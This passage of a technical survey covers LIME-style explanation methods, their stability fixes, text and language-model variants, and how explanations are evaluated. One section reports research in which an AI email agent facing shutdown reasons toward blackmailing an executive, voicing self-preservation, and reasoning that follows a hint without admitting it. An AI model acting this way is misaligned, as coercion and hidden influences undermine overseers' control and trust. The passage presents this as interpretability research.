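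2. It estimates how much the gap between the two correlations would vary with new random copies.
3. If the gap is large enough that a second run would very probably choose the same feature, it adds the feature and goes on.
4. If not, it calculates how many copies would make the gap significant, draws a larger set and starts again.

The calculation relies on random error shrinking with the square root of the number of copies. Suppose the gap must be at least 1.645 times its standard error, the usual threshold for the 5% significance level, but is 0.8 times its standard error with 1,000 copies. The program then needs 1,000 × (1.645 / 0.8)², or about 4,200 copies.

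With at most 10,000 copies, S-LIME raised the Jaccard index for the breast tumor's top five features from 0.59 to 0.85, and all runs agreed on the first four. With at most 100,000 copies, it raised the index for the top five from 0.26 to 1.0 for one sepsis patient and from 0.18 to 0.78 for the other.

In these comparisons, ordinary LIME had only 1,000 copies, so the improvement could come entirely from the larger samples. The test's contribution is to show when to stop adding copies. It cannot rank two features that matter equally, however many copies it uses, so the number of copies is capped. Zhou and colleagues address only the variation caused by chance and leave the settings to the user.

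### Drawing the copies closer

When the kernel is narrow, most of LIME's queries go to copies that have almost no weight. GLIME, by Tan and colleagues, avoids this by building the weights into the sampling, so explanations vary less by chance between runs. It helps little with the default kernel for tables, where even the most distant copies keep 41% of the full weight.

Tan and colleagues tested this on photographs of 100 kinds of object, with ten random seeds each. They used a kernel based on the number of hidden patches, with a width of 0.25. LIME's index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 copies, while GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400.

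This result at the smallest width may mean little for the version that hides patches. According to the published formula, the program hides each patch with probability 1 / (1 + e^(1/σ²)), where σ is the kernel width. At a width of 0.25, that is about one in nine million. In 400 copies of an image with 50 patches, the program would almost never hide any patch, so the copies would all be the original photograph. Runs on identical copies agree perfectly but give no information about the patches. At a width of 0.5, the probability is 1.8%, or about one hidden patch per copy, and the method can work as intended.

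Tan and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the number of copies that LIME and GLIME need, and GLIME's bound is exponentially smaller. Both bounds are far too high to be realistic. For 20 patches and a width of 0.25, GLIME's bound includes a factor of about 10³⁴.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds small random noise to the instance instead of hiding patches. It needs no replacement color, so it also removes one of the settings that affect LIME's explanations of images.

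### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME starts from a guess about each coefficient and lets the copies correct it. If the keep indicators are uncorrelated, the result is a weighted average,

(T × estimate from the copies + λ × prior guess) / (T + λ),

where T measures how much evidence the copies provide and λ is the user's confidence in the guess. LIME's ridge penalty is the special case with a guess of zero and a λ of 1.

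The guess is the same in every run, so giving it more weight makes the explanation more stable. It also reduces the effects of the settings and of small changes in the instance. But a wrong guess biases the explanation, a risk that Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list as BayLIME's limitation. Suppose two runs estimate 0.08 and 0.12, the correct value is 0.10 and the guess is 0.30. With λ equal to T, the results are 0.19 and 0.21. The difference between the runs has halved, but both results are now about twice the correct value.

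### Choosing informative copies

*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (Chugh, Prasad and Shah, 2026) introduces EAGLE, a method that selects the perturbed copies instead of relying on random draws. EAGLE starts with ten random copies and fits a Bayesian linear regression, which estimates each coefficient and its uncertainty. It then generates 1,000 candidates, sends the ten most useful to the model, updates the regression and repeats these steps until it has used 500 copies.

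EAGLE scores each candidate z by π(z) × zᵀVz, where π(z) is the candidate's weight and V describes the uncertainty of the regression coefficients. The score is high when z is close to the instance and changes a combination of features whose estimated effect is still uncertain. V depends on which copies the program has already used but not on the model's outputs. EAGLE therefore spreads its queries efficiently for a linear surrogate, but it does not target the places where the model's behavior changes.

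Chugh and colleagues compared the top five features across repeated runs for 50 instances per dataset. Four of the datasets are tables covering defendants, loan applicants, incomes and telescope signals, and the last two columns are for images. Tilia is a variant of LIME that uses a shallow decision tree as its surrogate.

| Method | COMPAS | German Credit | Adult Income | Magic | MNIST | ImageNet |
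|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| GLIME | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| BayLIME | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Tilia | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| EAGLE | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

EAGLE is the most stable on four of the six datasets. BayLIME hardly differs from LIME, as expected if its prior carries little information. GLIME is the most stable on ImageNet but less stable than LIME on every tabular dataset, probably because the models explained there are random forests. Their output is flat over short distances, so copies close to the instance provide little information and the feature ranking depends on chance.

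DLIME, another variant in the comparison, uses fixed groups of real rows to give the same explanation every time, but it scores only 0.12 to 0.41 on the four tables. A deterministic method should score 1, so something besides the random copies probably varied between the runs.

EAGLE is also slow. With 500 copies on the COMPAS data, it took 8.2 seconds per explanation, while LIME took 0.11. LIME could process roughly 40,000 copies in that time, which would cut its random error to about a ninth. Selecting copies is therefore worthwhile mainly when each query to the model is slow or expensive.

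### Pairs on either side of the decision boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, address small changes in the instance. A classifier has a decision boundary, where its predicted class changes, and two similar instances usually have the same stretch of boundary nearby. ABLE bases the explanation on that stretch:

1. It draws 150 points very close to the instance.
2. It moves each point as little as possible until the predicted class changes.
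3. It moves the result back just far enough to restore the original class.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the 150 pairs of points from steps 2 and 3.

Khadka and colleagues added a little noise to each instance and compared the top five features in the explanations before and after, using six datasets with three neural networks each. This test also measures variation from random sampling unless both explanations use the same random draws.

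| Method | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.878 |
| GLIME | 0.903 |
| ABLE, three variants that use gradients | 0.915 to 0.932 |
| ABLE, variant that uses only queries | 0.901 |

The averages are close, but single cases can differ greatly. For one network that classifies forest cover, LIME scored 0.311 and the best variant of ABLE scored 1.000. Khadka and colleagues state that all their variants are more stable on average than the alternatives, but the variant that uses only queries is slightly below GLIME. That variant is the only one that works without access to the model's gradients.

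Unlike LIME's coefficients, ABLE's describe what separates the two classes at the nearest boundary, even if the instance lies far from it.

### Tree surrogates

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replace LIME's linear surrogate with a neural decision tree, which uses gradual transitions instead of yes/no splits, to fit the model more closely. The tree fitted better than the linear surrogate on seven of the eight datasets but was less stable between runs on all eight. The difference in stability was small on most datasets and largest on one of handwritten digits, where the cosine similarity fell from 0.98 to 0.82. A more flexible surrogate can vary more between runs because it can follow the peculiarities of each random sample.

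They argue that some variation can be useful because it raises the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help only if the user could tell which run produced it.

They also prove that the tree's explanation changes gradually as the instance moves. The proof assumes that the tree stays the same, but LIME fits a new surrogate for every instance. In practice, the trees' explanations of neighboring instances were more alike than linear LIME's on four datasets and less alike on the other four. Tilia did well in the test by Chugh and colleagues, so trees are not always less stable. The outcome depends on the kind of tree and on the measure.

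| Remedy | What it changes | Cause it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Number of copies | Chance |
| GLIME | Where the copies fall | Chance, when the kernel is narrow |
| BayLIME | Adds a prior guess | Chance, and partly the other two |
| EAGLE | Which copies reach the model | Chance |
| ABLE | Uses pairs at the boundary | Small changes in the instance |
| Neural decision tree | Type of surrogate | Poor fit, not instability |

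None of these methods removes the need to choose settings. OptiLIME, a variant listed by Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, searches for a kernel width that balances stability against fit. Zhou and colleagues point out that this search does not make the explanation more stable at any given width.

### Stable explanations can be wrong

In Bouyahia and Kalogeratos's test on California house prices, linear LIME had a stability of 0.999, but its surrogate accounted for only 30% of the variation in the model's outputs on the perturbed copies. When the model's response is strongly curved, a straight line can be nearly the same in every run and still fit poorly.

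Zhang and colleagues call their COMPAS explanations trustworthy because repeated runs agreed and the same features came up for both defendants. The agreement between runs shows only that chance played a small role. One would also expect the same features for both defendants if LIME described the model's overall behavior instead of the two individual predictions.

Even with exact computation and independent features, LIME can credit a feature for what the model does far from the instance. In Amoukou and Brunel's example, the model uses X₃ only when X₆ is positive. X₃ has no effect at an instance with a negative X₆, but many of LIME's copies of that instance have a positive X₆. If the table has six features and half of its rows have a positive X₆, these copies hold 48% of the total weight at the default settings. The coefficient of X₃ is then 48% of what it would be if the model added X₃ in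 every case. Using more copies makes this figure more precise but does not bring it closer to zero.

This is consistent with Garreau and von Luxburg's result that unused features get a coefficient of zero. Their result applies to features that the model never uses, but this model uses X₃ for other instances, though not for this one.

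## How is the method applied to text and language models?

A text classifier returns class probabilities, so LIME can treat a text much like a table row, using words as the features and deleting them to vary the input. A model that writes text returns an answer instead of a number. The program then has to score each answer, distinguish the effect of a change from random variation, and limit the number of model calls.

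### Deleting words

In LIME for text, each distinct word is a feature. If a review contains "good" three times, the package keeps all three or deletes all three. According to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the package makes each copy of a text with d distinct words by drawing a number from 1 to d, each equally likely, and deleting that many distinct words at random. With 20 distinct words, about 250 of the default 5,000 copies lose exactly one word, or 12 to 13 copies for each word. LIME's default for tables almost never produces copies that change only one feature when there are many features.

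If t is the share of distinct words that a copy has lost, its default weight is

exp(−8 × (1 − √(1 − t))²).

For a 20-word text, a copy missing one word has a weight of 0.995, a copy missing ten has a weight of 0.50, and a copy missing 18 has a weight of 0.02.

Deleting a word requires no replacement value, but it often leaves off-distribution text that nobody would write. It can also leave a fluent sentence with a different meaning, as when removing "not" turns "The soup was not good" into praise. A program can instead replace the word with a placeholder. This keeps the other words in position, but most classifiers were not trained on text containing such a placeholder.

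### What a word's coefficient measures

The text version draws the number of deletions at random, as LIME's 2016 sampling rule does, so a word's coefficient is not a plain difference of averages. For a wide kernel and a text with many distinct words, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* shows that it is roughly proportional to

(average output when the copy keeps this word) − (the same average for the other words).

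The constant of proportionality is 3. For example, suppose a classifier outputs 1 if the text contains "terrible" and 0 otherwise. Copies that keep "terrible" have an average output of 1. Two thirds of the copies that keep a given other word also contain "terrible", so their average output is 2/3. The coefficient of "terrible" is therefore 3 × (1 − 2/3) = 1, and the other words get zero.

A harder case is a classifier that outputs 1 if a review contains either "food" or both "about" and "everything". If the review contains all three words, swapping any one of them has no effect, as in the earlier "a or b" example. For a long text and a wide kernel, the paper's formulas imply LIME coefficients of about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the other two words. These are close to the Shapley values of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. In 100 runs at the default settings on a review with 35 distinct words, the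 coefficients agreed with the theory.

Many simple classifiers represent a text by TF-IDF scores, which are high for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. If the classifier is a weighted sum of these scores, a word's LIME coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its score in the full text. The factor is above 1 because each text's vector of scores is scaled to a fixed length, so when LIME deletes words to make its copies, the scores of the remaining words rise.

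For text, too, the kernel width can change the sign of a coefficient. In one example, the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, a range that includes the default of 0.25. As with the theorem for tables, the number of copies that guarantees convergence is impractically large. It exceeds 10⁸⁰ for 20 distinct words at the default width.

### When the model writes an answer

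For a model that writes text, a feature can be a token (a word or piece of a word), a sentence, a retrieved document or an instruction. Using larger units makes the perturbed copies more readable and requires fewer coefficients, but it can't show which word in a sentence mattered.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, adapt LIME to sentences and give two ways to turn the response into a number:

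- **The probability of the original answer.** The program appends the original answer to each shortened prompt and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This takes one pass through the model, with no new text to write, but it requires access to token probabilities. The score also falls if the model would now give the same answer in different words.
- **The similarity of a new answer.** The model answers each shortened prompt afresh, and the program compares the new answer with the original. Rezaee and colleagues use BERTScore, which matches the tokens of two texts by how similar their meanings are in context. This works with any model, but each copy requires a full new answer.

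If a question has a short correct answer, the score can be based on the probability of that answer. Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, used the probability that the token after "3+2=" is "5". Their prompts combined this sum with at most one of seven instructions and any subset of ten worked examples, five of which were wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 combinations on two open models, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. A regression with one coefficient for each instruction and example explained 72% of the variation in the score for Mistral-7B and 77% for GPT-OSS-20B. Since they ran every combination and read the probabilities directly, most of the remaining variation must come from interactions between these parts of the prompt. Wrong examples made the correct answer less likely on both models, but correct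 examples did not always make it more likely.

### A worked example with three sentences

Suppose someone asks a language model "What should I cook?" after three other sentences:

- A: "Two of my guests are vegetarian."
- B: "Nobody at the table eats meat."
- C: "My kitchen is small."

The model answers "Mushroom risotto." The program keeps the question in every copy, deletes some of the other sentences and records the probability of the original answer. The following outputs are invented.

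| Sentences kept | Probability of "Mushroom risotto" |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.60 |
| B, C | 0.58 |
| A, C | 0.56 |
| A, B | 0.54 |
| A | 0.50 |
| B | 0.52 |
| C | 0.12 |
| None | 0.10 |

Deleting one sentence at a time compares the first row with each of the next three. A LIME-style regression with equal weights uses all eight rows. For each sentence, it compares the average over the rows that include the sentence with the average over the rows that leave it out.

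| Sentence | Effect of deleting only this sentence | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Deleting one part at a time ranks the kitchen first, because A and B mean nearly the same thing and either one is enough without the other. People often repeat themselves in prompts, so this failure is likely to be more common in text than in tables.

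### Chance and cost

If the probabilities are hidden, the program can only generate new answers and count how many suggest risotto. The largest effect of a single deletion is the drop from 0.60 to 0.54, and the program needs about 540 answers to each of the two prompts for this difference to be twice its standard error. The joint effect of B reaches twice its standard error with eight answers to each of the eight prompts, 64 in total, because it is larger and every answer contributes to its estimate.

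Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, account for random variation in a model's answers. They replace one token with words of similar meaning and collect several answers to the original prompt and to each changed prompt. They then compare how similar the answers are between the two prompts with how similar they are within each prompt. If the answers to the changed prompt differ from the original answers no more than the original answers differ from each other, there is no sign of an effect. The method gives each token an effect size and a p-value. In their example, a request for legal advice, a strong effect of the person's name would be a reason to investigate.

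An important token can still get a low score. If the program replaces "doctor" with "physician", the answers should hardly change, even if they depend entirely on the person being a doctor. With 100 tokens, a 5% significance level would flag about five by chance alone. Testing those 100 tokens with five replacements each and 20 answers per replacement would take 10,000 answers for one explanation.

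### Making fewer calls

Rezaee and colleagues' version of LIME makes at most 1,000 copies per prompt, a limit that any prompt of ten or more sentences reaches. As an alternative, they collect 20,000 prompts and answers from the model in advance and train a small network to identify which prompt sentences fit a given sentence of an answer. They then use it to train a second network to pick the influential sentences without further calls to the language model. LIME makes the same number of calls after 20 prompts at its limit. However, the networks have to be trained separately for each model and kind of task.

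They tested the methods on prompts that list facts about a person and ask for a short biography. For a chosen sentence of the biography, each method selected the facts that mattered. The model then wrote one biography from only those facts and another from all the others. The score is the degree to which the first supports the chosen sentence minus the degree to which the second does. With Llama-3.1-8B as the model, the results were:

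| Method | Needs token probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, probability of the original sentence | Yes | 0.149 |
| LIME, similarity of a new answer | No | 0.131 |
| Deleting one sentence at a time | Yes | 0.123 |
| The trained networks | No | 0.108 |
| The model's own ratings of the sentences | No | 0.066 |

LIME did slightly better than the new method, and joint deletion did slightly better than single deletion. But selecting more facts tends to raise the score, since a method that selected every fact would leave none for the second biography. Small differences may reflect how many facts each method selects. The ranking also varies between models. With Gemma-2-9B, the model's own ratings scored 0.289, ahead of LIME with new answers at 0.250 and the trained networks at 0.228.

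*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls the closed model only once, to generate the answer. A smaller open model, Qwen-8B, then computes how probable that fixed answer is under each perturbed prompt. The regression gives more weight to perturbed prompts that stay close to the original in the smaller model's vector space. Each part's score is its share of the total absolute coefficients, so the scores do not show whether a part made the answer more or less likely.

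Picov and Goru marked the five words they considered most influential in each of 50 general-knowledge questions. They compared RoPE-LIME with gSMILE, which gets a new answer from the closed model for every altered copy, and gave each method 60 copies. RoPE-LIME had an F1 score of 0.51 and gSMILE 0.37, where 1 means perfect agreement with the marked words.

They also compared RoPE-LIME with leaving out one sentence at a time, using questions with supporting passages in which annotators had marked the sentences that contain the evidence.

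| Sentences in the passages | Questions | F1, leaving one out | F1, RoPE-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 96 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| 4–5 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 6–8 | 99 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 9–11 | 99 | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 12 or more | 24 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

The comparison gives RoPE-LIME two advantages. Picov and Goru tried a range of sampling settings on these same questions and reported the best one for each row. In the last row, the second-best setting scored only 0.48. RoPE-LIME also appears to have used more copies. For 11 sentences, their formula gives about 21 copies if its logarithm is natural, while leaving out one sentence at a time takes 11.

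A larger concern is that the scores may not describe the closed model that wrote the answer, because they measure how Qwen-8B's evaluation of that answer depends on the prompt. If the closed model produced the answer from its training and ignored the passage, the scores could still mark the passage as essential. Agreement with human annotators would not reveal the mistake, because annotators also mark the sentences that should matter, whether or not the closed model used them.

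### Rewriting instead of deleting

Another language model can fill the gaps so that every copy is fluent. In an earlier method, LLiMe, the language model paraphrases the whole text. These copies are realistic, but a paraphrase can change the vocabulary, word order and tone at once, so the regression cannot separate their effects on the output.

In *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the program chooses which words each copy keeps, and the rewriting model must repeat those words exactly and fill only the gaps. Each choice of kept words yields only one copy. A single call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 produces all 20 copies used in an explanation. The new words should preserve the classifier's label in half of the copies and reverse it in the rest, where "terrible" might become "great" but not "poor". A copy's weight is the average of two similarities to the original, one based on shared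 words and one on meaning.

The test used 50 short texts from each of three tasks, classified by versions of BERT, an older language model. For each text, people had marked the words that justify the label. The score is the chance that a method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, so random ranking scores 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
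| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on LIME by 34% to 135%, and they attribute LIME's low scores to broken text. But broken text should add noise, which would pull scores toward 0.5. LIME's score of 0.255 for grammatical errors is far below that, which means it usually ranked the marked words below the others. Reversing LIME's rankings would give 0.745 for grammatical errors and 0.664 for hate speech, both better than LIME-LLM's scores.

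One possible cause is that LIME's weights referred to the wrong class, such as "acceptable" for sentences that were all unacceptable. The same mistake would reverse the weights for about half of the film reviews, which were a mix of positive and negative, giving the observed score near 0.5. The comparison with Partition SHAP, a Shapley method that also works by deletion, is probably a better guide. In that comparison, the advantage is 0.05 on grammatical errors, 0.11 on hate speech and 0.15 on film reviews.

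Even these gains may not all come from explaining the classifier more accurately. The program prioritizes masking words that already look important, such as strong sentiment words. A 20-word sentence has 20 coefficients to estimate from only 20 copies, so the choice of masks can affect the result. A rewriting model that has learned which words carry sentiment could make the explanation match human judgment, regardless of what the classifier actually uses.

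The label-reversing copies also change what a coefficient means. Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.95 probability of being negative, which falls to 0.60 if "terrible" is deleted and to 0.05 if it is replaced with "great". The effect of the word is 0.35 by deletion and 0.90 by reversal. Both are legitimate measures of different things, and a mixture of neutral and reversing copies gives a number in between. If the program reverses "terrible" and masks "film" in the same copy, part of the effect of the reversal is attributed to "film" until other copies separate the two.

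The choice of rewriting model also affects the results. With GPT-4.1 in place of Claude, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, below that of Integrated Gradients. With Gemini 3 Flash, the film review score was 0.682, but the score on grammatical errors fell from 0.598 to 0.544. LLiMe produced no valid explanation for 86% of the hate speech examples, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases.

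Deletion is easier to interpret than rewriting because the changes are easy to see and no second model is involved. The case for rewriting is strongest when deletion destroys the property being classified. For example, a classifier that looks for grammatical errors will find new ones in almost any text from which words have been randomly deleted.

### Resampling a model's written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The sentences of that text can be features too, and the natural source of replacements is the model itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure the importance of a sentence as follows:

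1. They keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence and let the model finish it 100 times.
2. They cut the text just before the sentence and again let the model finish it 100 times, so that it writes a new sentence in that place.
3. They set aside the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. They compare how often each final answer occurs in the two sets of runs.

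The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ more. Unlike a single-swap effect, it has no sign. It also includes the change's later effects, because the model rewrites all the sentences that follow.

Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 chains of thought from a 14-billion-parameter model on ten hard mathematics problems. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and turned back, had the most influence on the final answer. In another common test, which interrupts the model after each sentence and asks for an answer, calculations appear to matter most. The two findings are compatible because a calculation lets the model give the answer, but once the plan is in place, the model would usually make the same calculation again.

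The chains had 144 sentences on average, so resampling one chain from every sentence takes about 14,400 continuations. Writing a replacement sentence by hand would be simpler, but Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that such edits can understate a sentence's influence. In their main scenario, an AI agent that handles a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and is about to shut it down. The agent's reasoning sometimes leads to blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences that might prevent this, such as expressions of doubt, which they wrote by hand or took from another model or a different run of the same model. For comparison, they sampled new sentences from the model at the same point in its reasoning and kept those with the intended meaning.

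The edited sentences mostly changed the blackmail rate by close to zero. The resampled ones had much larger effects, up to a complete elimination of blackmail in some cases. Macar and colleagues also checked how often the text right after the insertion simply carried on as before, and repeated this check on mathematics problems:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Ignored, blackmail | Ignored, mathematics |
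|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 22.5% |
| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 32.3% |

The pattern reverses in mathematics, where the model ignored handwritten sentences least often. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context. The blackmail result may also be partly due to the content of the sentences, since a handwritten "Actually, I'm not sure about this" fits anywhere, while a resampled "However, that's speculative" refers to the specific idea before it.

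The model may also bring back an idea after the program has removed it. Macar and colleagues therefore resample repeatedly and count how many rounds it takes until the idea stays away. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four rounds, and their absence hardly changed the decision to blackmail. Plans were harder to remove and had more influence. The measure of influence uses only runs in which the idea never returns, so it selects runs by their later text. A run that has already turned away from blackmail is less likely to mention a blackmail plan, so part of the measured influence could be the effect of the decision on whether the plan appears.

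Some influences on a model's answer are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint toward a wrong answer, and picked 40 chains of thought that followed the hint without mentioning it. They moved the first few sentences of each chain to a prompt without the hint, let the model continue, and repeated this with more and more sentences. The share of wrong answers usually rose gradually with the number of sentences moved. Replacing one sentence at a time would therefore show only small effects, even though the sentences together carry the hint's influence.

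Another experiment, on job applications, used a design that needs less compute. Instead of resampling one chain of thought many times, it generated 500 chains for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the results over groups of similar sentences. For one résumé, "But the question is whether to interview" raised the chance of an interview by 4.9 percentage points, and "So maybe he's too senior" lowered it by 2.7. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect of its own, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

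## How can anyone tell whether such an explanation is right?

Nobody has a list of correct scores for a complicated model, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They try the method on models simple enough to read, measure how well the surrogate model fits, delete the features with the highest scores, or check whether people make better decisions with the explanation. Each test can expose a bad explanation, but passing it doesn't prove the explanation right. The most dependable check is to decide exactly what one wants to know about the model and then query the model to find out.

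Whether a score is right depends on the question it is meant to answer. In the earlier example of two drugs, three methods gave the same drug a negative, a zero and a positive score, and each was correct for the question its method answered. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order. They argue that we can learn about the model from such disagreement only if the methods make the same choices, for example about replacement values.

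An explanation can convince people (plausibility) without reflecting what the model does (faithfulness). For example, if a classifier recognizes wolves by the snow behind them, a map that highlights the wolf's face is plausible but not faithful.

### Models whose workings are known

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models they could read. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs as positive or negative, and limited each model to ten words for any one review. The words a model used were the correct explanation. LIME's ten-word explanations recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did much worse on the decision trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

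This measure, called recall, is the share of the words the model used that the explanation includes. It doesn't penalize irrelevant words, so if a model used four words, an explanation with those four and six irrelevant ones would score 100%. Recall also ignores the size and sign of the coefficients. A method that works on a ten-word model can still fail on a large neural network, where people need explanations.

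When researchers plant a fault in a complex model, they know at least part of the correct explanation. Sarpong and Commey describe a protocol for text in which researchers add artificial cue words to the training data, verify that the trained model relies on them, and check whether explanations rank these words near the top. The verification matters because a model can learn a different rule from the one behind the data, which the 2008 test of EXPLAIN did not rule out.

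Another check replaces the model's weights with random numbers. If the explanation hardly changes, it cannot be describing what the model learned. Guided backpropagation, a gradient-based method for images, fails this check. LIME uses only the model's outputs, which change along with the weights, so passing the check is weak evidence that its explanations are right.

### How well the surrogate fits

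The usual measure of LIME's fidelity is the weighted R² of its surrogate model:

R² = 1 − [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² ] / [ Σ π(z) · (f(z) − m)² ],

where m is the weighted average of the model's outputs on the copies. R² is 1 if the surrogate reproduces every output, and 0 if it does no better than predicting the average every time.

LIME can calculate its coefficients correctly and R² can still be low. For the four-feature model at (1,0,0,1), R² is 0.32 with the default kernel, although each coefficient is exactly the average it should be. The coefficients leave out most of the variation in the outputs because the model's rule is an interaction.

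A surrogate can have a high R² and still be seriously wrong about the instance being explained. Suppose a lender's model uses ten independent features with quartile bins. Its approval score is 0.2 plus 0.06 for each feature in the same bin as a certain applicant's, but 0 if the first five features all match. The applicant therefore scores 0. Only about five of LIME's 5,000 perturbed copies match the applicant on all five features, so the exception barely affects the fit. R² is about 0.9, yet the surrogate predicts 0.79 for the applicant, and all ten coefficients count in favor of approval.

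Comparing the surrogate's prediction for the instance with f(x) would expose this error. But a match at that one point is little evidence that the explanation is right, since KernelSHAP's surrogate, for example, matches f(x) by design, however the model behaves nearby.

The surrogate can also fit perfectly on copies that could never occur. In the earlier example, where two columns are always equal, LIME's surrogate without a penalty reproduces the model exactly, so R² is 1. However, its coefficients of 11 and −10 describe effects that appear in no real case.

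People outside the company that runs a model may be unable to measure the fit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider an auditor who sees a sample of real cases with the model's decisions and explanations but cannot submit new inputs. They treat an explanation as a simple classifier plus a region where it should agree with the model. They prove that the auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, because only cases inside a region can test its explanation. With ten independent features, a region that covers one quartile bin of each contains about one case in a million, so the auditor would need about ten million cases to expect ten inside it.

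Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such an auditor needs more access to the model. They also consider a good local fit necessary but not sufficient, since a provider could achieve it and still mislead people in other ways.

### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the features with the highest scores and measures how far the model's output falls. If the explanation is right, the output should fall further than it does when random features are removed. Some versions delete features one after another and plot the output, while others start from an empty or blurred input and add features back.

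A test's result can be circular if the test removes features in the same way as the explanation method. For example, if a test removes one feature by averaging over its values, no other method can beat EXPLAIN, because EXPLAIN ranks features by the quantity that the test measures.

Regression methods have a similar advantage on a measure called infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output predicted from the scores for each perturbation and the actual change. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the scores with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to the test's own perturbations. The researcher's choice of perturbations therefore partly determines which method does best.

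An explanation method and the test used to check it can also share an error. In the model with two equal columns, a deletion test that sets x₁ to 0 confirms the score of 11, although the resulting copy could not occur. A test called ROAR avoids such copies by retraining the model after removing features, but it then measures the retrained model rather than the one being explained.

#### Random rankings that pass

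Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, checked whether deletion tests for images can distinguish real explanations from random ones. For four image classifiers, they selected between 10% and 50% of the pixels, following either an explanation method's map or a random map, and deleted them, blurred them or replaced them with average colors.

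Deletion did poorly at separating random maps from real ones on all four classifiers. Replacing pixels with average colors did poorly on the three convolutional networks, and blurring did poorly on one of them. Removing scattered pixels often changed the predicted class even when the object was still easy to see. A method can therefore score well because removing the pixels its map highlights damages the image, even if the map missed what the classifier relied on. LIME was not tested, but the same problem arises whenever a deletion test is used to judge its image explanations.

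Cohen and colleagues propose a different test, in which an image generator, Stable Diffusion, redraws the map's highest-scoring areas to look like the classifier's second choice. The map gets credit only if the classifier then switches to that class. This test separated real maps from random ones, and its ranking of methods agreed better with people's preferences. It also reversed some earlier results. On the convolutional networks, the older tests favored SmoothGrad, whose maps are scattered, while the new one favored GradCAM or FullGrad.

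The new test works only for classes that the generator can draw, and agreement with people's preferences is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. A method's credit also depends on how much its map of the redrawn image overlaps with the redrawn area or with its earlier map for the new class. A method that highlighted the same pixels in every image would therefore always get full credit for overlap.

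#### The size of a response and its meaning

Lei You (2026), in *DECAF*, argues that the size of a change in output does not show what the change means. DECAF takes two inputs that differ in one factor, such as the background of a photograph, and reveals both gradually from the same uninformative starting point. At each step, it records the difference between the model's two outputs:

- If the difference has the same sign as the final difference, it counts as evidence.
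- If it has the opposite sign, it counts as contradiction.
- If the final difference is negligible, every earlier difference counts as fragility.

In a study of 72 image classifiers, the largest of these three quantities agreed with independently measured behavior in 96.4% of cases, compared with 35.0% for size alone. The cases were designed to have nearly equal sizes, so size alone could hardly do better than a one-in-three guess. Changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%, with evidence barely changing and fragility more than quadrupling. A large response partway through a deletion test may likewise result from how the test removes parts of the input.

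Sarpong and Commey report that an explanation method ranked highest by one measure of faithfulness is often ranked lowest by another.

### Experiments with people

An explanation can also be judged by what people do with it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran three such experiments in 2016.

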